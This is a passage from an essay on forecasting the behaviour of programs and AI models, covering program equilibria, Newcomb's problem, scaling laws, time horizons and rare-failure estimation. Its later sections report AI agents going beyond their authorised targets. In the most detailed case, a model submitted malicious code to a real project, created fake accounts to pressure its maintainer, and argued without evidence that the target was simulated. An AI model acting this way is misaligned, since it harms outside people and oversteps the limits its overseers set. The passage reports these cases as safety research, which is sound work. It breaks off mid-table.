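Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the match repeats every four rounds. A million is divisible by four, so round 1,000,000 is the same as round 4, and Player 2 wins it. For two three-state machines, nine rounds are always enough to find the cycle. The order that took more than 500 rounds to emerge in Wolfram's tournament can therefore be calculated from nine rounds of each match.

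Finding the best machine of a given size is harder than forecasting one match. Wolfram's formula gives about 10^23 ways to build a ten-state machine, too many to try even if each match takes a fraction of a second.

The richer programs later in the study make a stronger case that the match has to be run. Some of these players choose each move by running a cellular automaton on all the opponent's past moves, for as many steps as there have been moves. Their memory grows with every round, so the limit of m × n no longer applies. Wolfram played all 16 of the simplest rules against each other. Most matches soon had a clear winner, but when rule 6 played rule 7, neither was clearly ahead after 500 rounds and no repetition had appeared. Both rules behave simply on their own, and rule 6 is XOR.

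Five hundred rounds is not much evidence, given that Wolfram's own four-colour automaton looked random for 251 steps and then settled on one colour. The most successful of the 16 rules was also easy to predict, because it either repeated the same move or alternated, and forced its opponents to do the same.

Other players were Turing machines, which work on the list of past moves until they reach a stopping condition. Some never stop and so never move, in which case Wolfram treats the payoff as undefined. If we allow Turing machines of every size, no program can always tell whether a player will ever move, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Wolfram is therefore right that no general method can forecast every match between programs. To show that a particular match has no shortcut, he would need a separate argument about those two players.

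### Reading the code instead of running it

Players who can read each other's code may be able to predict each other without simulation. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which each player submits a program. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, so two copies of it cooperate. Comparing the texts takes about as many steps as they have characters, and the program contains no loops, so it always finishes.

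With the payoffs above, both players get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He proves that programs of this kind can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 1. So in one equilibrium, Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 defects a quarter of the time, which gives them 1.5 and 2.25 on average. A forecaster who knows only that the players are in a program equilibrium can't tell which of these outcomes will occur.

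The text comparison is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a 2016 paper on programs with limited computing time, points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make both programs defect.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent but avoids the regress. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The innermost program cooperates, and each of the others copies that move in turn. An opponent that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 on average, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) notes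 that programs like this treat opponents that act alike the same way, even if their texts differ.

Another approach is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The paper proves that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule.

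Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates, and B that the second does. The argument is then:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □A implies B. Likewise, □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. From these two steps, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove "□P implies P", they also prove P. With "A and B" as P, they prove that both FairBots cooperate.

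The proof of Löb's theorem relies on careful self-reference, although the theorem looks like circular reasoning. Suppose the axioms prove "□P implies P", and let S be a sentence that means "if S has a proof, then P is true". If S has a proof, the axioms can also prove that it has one, because a proof can be checked mechanically. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, so □S implies □P. By assumption, □P implies P, so □S implies P. This is what S means, so we have proved S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

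If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Its main weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

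A practical FairBot has to stop searching at some maximum proof length. A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two such FairBots still cooperate if that length is large enough. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so searching them all would usually take much longer than running a simple opponent. Proof search can settle a case where mutual simulation would never finish, but it is not generally a fast way to predict what programs will do.

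### The predictor in Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Some philosophers would take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Others would take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million.

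Newcomb's problem needs a predictor only slightly better than chance, although Nozick thought it required an almost infallible one. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice people make. People who take one box average R × $1,000,000, and those who take both average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger whenever R is above 0.5005. Lewis gives the same threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He describes simulating a replica of the chooser as the ideal method of prediction, but notes that a very poor replica would be enough.

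A predictor this good could use statistics about groups instead of a replica, as Neal (2026) shows in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. In his example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor guesses each group's more common choice, it is right for 73% of people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. If it also predicts one box for some randomly chosen people in the larger group, it can be right for 77% of each.

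The overall success rate would be misleading here. In this population 85% take both boxes, so a predictor that always answered "both" would be right 85% of the time. But it would never put money in the closed box, so you could learn nothing about the contents from someone's choice.

Evidence from real choices suggests that such rough prediction is feasible. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small Newcomb problem and told them, falsely, that a program had analysed their earlier answers. Afterwards they found a simple rule that used those answers and would have been right for about 70% of the people who made each choice. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. Aaronson wrote a program that predicted which of two keys a person would press next, using only crude patterns in their earlier presses,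 and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. He compares this with a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers predicted which of two buttons people would press at least four seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy.

Telling people how accurate the predictor is may change what they choose, and so make the figure wrong. Neal proposes testing different figures on new groups until the announced accuracy matches the accuracy the predictor can achieve. For example, if people who hear "70%" turn out to be only 65% predictable, the predictor tries a lower figure on the next group. Neal expects that a matching figure exists but says this is an empirical question.

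People may even respond to a fake predictor. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people, many of whom chose between boxes containing a few dollars. When told falsely that an AI system had predicted their choice, 41 to 45% took only the closed box, compared with 15 to 26% when a random device decided the contents. In another experiment, the supposed AI gave each person the same prediction five times in a row. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices, so someone looking at its record might have thought it was learning.

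Neal argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail, because some choices depend on whether a particular memory happens to come to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. This is plausible for people who hesitate, but not for everyone. Lewis wrote that he would take the thousand dollars however reliable the predictor was, so anyone who had read his paper could have predicted his choice without simulating him.

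No one has proved that exact prediction generally requires a copy of the decision-maker. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that even with unlimited time, a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation. They tried several ways to make the conjecture precise but could not settle it.

Neal argues that the right choice depends on the predictor's method. If it uses statistics, he recommends taking both boxes. If it runs a simulation detailed enough to be conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Taking one box might then cause the predictor to put the million in, so he recommends taking one.

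### Predicting one's own decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies the self-reference argument behind the time hierarchy theorem to decisions. He treats a decider as a program that answers yes or no within a time limit T, counting silence as no. Any method, including one a decider uses on itself, that correctly predicts the answers of all such deciders must sometimes take longer than T. Lloyd concludes that even if physics determines people's decisions, they feel free because they generally cannot know what they will decide without going through the decision or a process at least as long.

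Like the time hierarchy theorem, this result allows quick predictions in particular cases. A lifelong vegetarian knows before opening a menu that they will not order the steak. Lloyd sometimes overstates his conclusion, as when he writes that simulating yourself is less efficient than simply being yourself.

Aaronson objects that the argument also doesn't rule out somebody else predicting the decision. An outside predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the decider, and can reach the answer first by running the same steps on a faster machine. Lloyd gives an example in which the predictor needed even less computing power. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

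## Forecasting AI from trends across models

Lloyd's wife could predict his order because she had watched him order many times. Developers can make predictions about an AI model before it exists by studying smaller models built in the same way and extrapolating the trend. That calculation takes minutes, while training a large model can take months.

### How a scaling law works

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37. At a loss of 2, the token that comes next typically gets a probability of about 1 in 7.

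A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. Researchers make and test one as follows:

1. Train many small models, varying the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens D. A run takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.
2. Find the curve that best fits the losses.
3. Use the curve to calculate the loss of a much larger model.
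4. Train the larger model and compare.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters and published this fit:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no one can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data. When N and D are balanced to minimize the loss, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−0.154) as the computing power C grows. The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the computing power therefore removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69, and a hundred times removes about half.

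The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about the same computing power. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. The smaller model should therefore be better, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests.

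DeepMind never released the raw results, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published figures and got a different fit:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| Parameters and training tokens | Loss by the 2022 fit | Loss by the 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion, 300 billion | 2.08 | 2.09 |
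| 280 billion, 300 billion (Gopher) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The fits nearly agree at the largest sizes they are based on, but diverge beyond them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting the formula to the DeepMind runs that used less computing power and predicting those that used more, up to 50 times as much as the largest run in the fit. The predictions became less accurate as this gap in computing power grew.

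A poor extrapolation can waste a lot of computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that favoured very large models trained on relatively little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs instead of finished ones. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty, so their developers had used too much of their computing power on model size.

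Small models are also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They could not recover a usable law from only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one from 256. Even then, estimates from separate samples of runs differed widely for much larger models, because each implied a different value for the loss that remains at any scale.

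The formula is an empirical law that predicts an average without simulating the network or using any of its weights. The average is smooth partly because it covers an enormous number of tokens. For that one summary, the formula is an excellent shortcut, since a few operations on a calculator replace a training run of about 6 × 10^23 operations. But physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found their constants by fitting a curve, and the fit does not guarantee that the curve continues.

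### From average loss to particular skills

A developer usually wants to know whether a model will be able to do something, such as write a working program, but a large improvement in one skill can barely change the average loss. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the model's probability for the right token there rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002, far too little to notice on a fitted curve.

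In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring could create the jump. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently, then the whole answer is right with probability p^10:

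| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Steady progress on single tokens then looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether smoother scoring always removes the jump. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and separately with the Brier score. Performance still improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer's argument therefore accounts for some jumps but not all.

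Smoother scoring can help a forecaster who extrapolates the chance of getting each token right and then converts it into the chance of getting the whole answer right. But the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 90% per token and the true figure is 93%, the chance of a correct ten-token answer is 48% instead of the predicted 35%.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related a model's score on a task to its loss by an exponential formula. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

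The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, and a different setup can produce different trends. The same researchers compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three tasks followed different trends in the two sets of results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one set but improved steadily in the other. The groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices they gave the models. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

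In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still called reliable prediction of task scores a challenge, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues repeated the 39% figure in October. They also report that models with equal loss tend to have equal skills, even when they differ in size and design, but only if they were trained on the same data. A developer can therefore often tell which of two designs will be more capable for the same cost without knowing what either will be able to do.

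Behaviour is harder to predict than capability, because a model may not do everything it can. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Astra was the more capable model, so a forecast that trespassing would increase with capability would have been wrong. One test of two models doesn't establish a trend, and the next model could differ as much in either direction.

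### Forecasts and outcomes

Many forecasts skip the loss and extend a trend in benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test tasks. At the turn of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
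|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of such rapid change, although some of the later respondents had already seen higher scores from OpenAI's o3 model. The revenue forecasts were much less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

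Enthusiasts sometimes guessed too high. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the end of 2025 the top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 169 by the end of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September. The combined trend held up well, but it leaves out how models differ across skills. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but higher on software.

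#### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress using tasks timed by how long they take human experts. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

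In January 2026 the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra reasoned that slightly less than two doublings would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress seemed faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She withdrew the forecast in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

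In November, METR published results from a task set that included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's January range but far below her revised figure, with about six weeks of the year left.

The forecast depends mostly on the choice of trend. Starting from five hours, a year of doubling every seven months leads to 16 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate that Faisal gives, leads to 50. Anyone who forecasts with a single straight line has to decide which years to fit.

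Another forecast went out of date even sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

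New training methods pose a particular risk to forecasts based on trends like these. In 2025 developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that this might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without a very large jump.

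A later forecast, about tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning, was too cautious. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models' time horizon on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

#### How well the trend is measured

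Judging these forecasts also depends on how accurately METR can measure the outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to test it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. METR's November update used longer tasks, but its title still describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

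The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

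Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress, however. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

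### What one model will do

Even a perfect forecast of a model's horizon would leave its success on a given task uncertain. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours and found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of about 50% success was therefore poor for most of these tasks, though it fairly described the group as a whole.

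Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

Average scores are least informative about rare acts. Suppose a model takes some destructive action in one task out of a million. Even if each such task counts as a complete failure, the model's average score falls by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and a benchmark of a few hundred tasks will almost certainly contain no case. If users give the model 100 million tasks a week, it will take the action about 100 times in that week, while the curve of average scores across models can stay smooth.

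All copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that triggers one of these acts in one copy is likely to trigger it in others. The acts therefore don't cancel out over many tasks, as the random motions of molecules do in a gas. Predicting such an act requires evidence about that model and that kind of situation, and a trend fitted to the average scores of earlier models contains neither.

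## Forecasting an AI model by testing it

The direct way to get evidence about how a model behaves in one kind of situation is to run it in that situation, many times if possible. Even a large test covers only a tiny share of what users will later ask, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from the test runs to untested cases.

### One token after another

A language model has a fixed number of layers, each of which does a round of arithmetic on the results of the previous one. After the last layer, the software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the layers again. A computer can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time because they already exist, but each new token depends on the ones before it. If a model with 100 layers writes 5,000 tokens, the last token comes after about 500,000 successive rounds of arithmetic.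 The normal way to find out what a model will write is therefore to run it.

Written-out reasoning makes this chain longer. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that this can let transformers, the usual design for language models, solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each stored value. If it has to answer at once, it can solve only problems that fit a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It can't even determine whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. If it first writes T tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, because each token can record one gate's output for use in later steps. Li's team also trained small transformers on serial tasks such as repeated squaring, the operation in Rivest's time-lock puzzles. Writing out the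 steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't identify which short problems a particular model will get wrong. The positive results also assume weights chosen to suit the circuit, possibly different ones for each input length, and training may never produce those weights.

In 2025 Yuxi Liu and colleagues proposed the serial scaling hypothesis, which holds that some problems need a long chain of dependent steps, and that more processors or a wider network cannot replace more steps in sequence for these problems. Their formal argument depends on the widely held but unproved belief that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every problem in P. Treating P-completeness as evidence of hardness depends on a similar belief.

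Neither result shows that a trained model is irreducible, and nobody has proved this conjecture for any language model in use. A forecaster may know something that lets them skip the model's work. For example, if a model correctly squares a number a thousand times, reducing by a modulus each time, anyone who knows the factors of the modulus can predict its answer in far fewer steps. Many answers are even easier to predict, such as "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France.

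A general technique called speculative decoding also saves a modest amount of time. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so a correct draft yields several tokens for one pass through the large model's layers. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues reported in 2022 that this made a model two to three times faster without changing its outputs. The speedup is a constant factor, as it is when Rule 30 is updated in blocks.

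### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a model fails at some kind of task with probability p, independently in each run. The chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This equals 5% when p is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/N, N runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

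After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but clean runs alone can't show that.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. A tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 runs, but whether the model fails may depend almost entirely on the prompt. In that case, the 10,000 runs provide little more information than 100 would, and as many as 3% of the prompts users write could still cause failures.

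A measured failure rate also depends on which runs gave the model an opportunity to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. All four cases came from tests built by one outside partner, and the rate among those tests must have been much higher.

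### Extrapolating from near misses

Tests that produce no failures can provide more information than the number of runs, because some prompts may have come close to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a prompt came using its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a new answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refused in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

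The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Plot −ln(−ln p) for each against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to shares too small for the test to contain.

The statistical theory of extreme values gives a reason to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions. If Q is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the line means that −ln Q shrinks as a fixed power of n. In the following invented example, it halves whenever n grows tenfold:

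| One prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln Q | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Elicitation probability Q | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 3,000 | 1.8% | 14% |

In this case, a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably not detect the behaviour. But among 100,000 prompts, the one most likely to produce it would do so about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so if that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of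 thousands. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some prompt would succeed more often than not.

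They extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, while a widely used model may receive billions. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that such forecasts can be much too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that users later supply. For all eleven language models in the study, the forecast underestimated how often answers to real user prompts labelled "toxic" would begin with an offensive word. The paper also proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two small experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

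Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by ordinary sampling takes a very large number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs far fewer. It samples from a version of the model that researchers have made unsafe by altering its internal activity, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance from the original and a one-in-ten chance from the unsafe version. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will contain about a hundred copies of the answer, each with a weight of 1/100,000. Adding these weights and dividing by the thousand samples gives the correct estimate of one in a million. A thousand samples from the original would almost certainly contain no copies. As with rare-event sampling for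 Mercury's orbit, the gain is in sampling efficiency, and someone still has to think of the prompt to test.

### Wolfram's theory of bugs

Wolfram's July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* collects simple programs that pass every test up to some point and then fail. One is a Turing machine with three internal states and two symbols. It takes a number n in binary and appears to compute n + 1, giving the right answer for every input from 0 to 14. For 15, it gives 20. It fails again at 31, 47 and every other number whose binary form ends in 1111. No three-state machine that eventually fails at this task gets further before its first error. One four-state machine is right up to 62 and then gives 72 for 63.

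Wolfram attributes such surprises to irreducibility, and argues that no finite number of runs of an irreducible program can rule out a surprise in the next one. He adds that failures can be arbitrarily rare, and that when he explored simple programs, exceptions often appeared only after thousands or even billions of cases. He extends the argument to neural networks and doubts that anyone can be sure what they will do, though his essay contains no experiments with them.

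However, his example doesn't depend on irreducibility. The last four binary digits of n show whether the machine will give the wrong answer, so its failures can be predicted without running it. The tests missed the problem because they went through the inputs in order and had not reached one ending in 1111. A tester who drew 47 inputs at random from a wide range would have had a 95% chance of finding the fault. Finitely many tests cannot prove a rule about infinitely many inputs, whether or not the system is irreducible.

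A proof can establish how a simple enough program behaves on every input, which tests cannot do. Wolfram found 17 two-state machines that compute n + 1. They fall into three types, and for each type he gave a formal proof that the machines compute n + 1 for every input. For a large neural network, a forecaster usually has only tests, so the choice of inputs matters as much as their number.

### Replaying an attack

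In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of the project into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

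AISI then replayed the run to find out what the model's behaviour depended on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary written by the model. The researchers took the summary made just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses it would have received online. They also asked the model directly about the same situation.

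With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the clarifications did not lower its rate of attack. With all 16, it continued the attack (which includes preparing further steps) in all 25 runs. By the same arithmetic as for clean runs, this implies a rate of at least about 88% in that situation. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though that is still a high rate for a direct prohibition.

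Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, and slight or absent for the rest.

In this experiment, the model's answers to direct questions would have been very poor forecasts of what it did, though they were quicker to get than a long run. The questions concerned harm, scope and whether the maintainer was real, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could predict its own next action if asked to. A direct question is also a different input from an unfinished task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training meant to prevent harmful acts carries over better to direct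 questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about that training to test the idea.

As Mythos 5 went on with the task, it also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion, all of which favoured continuing the task. In 12% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 on the system clock as a sign of a simulated future, when the year really was 2026.

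### When the test differs from the use

To find out how general the problem was, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models in them:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
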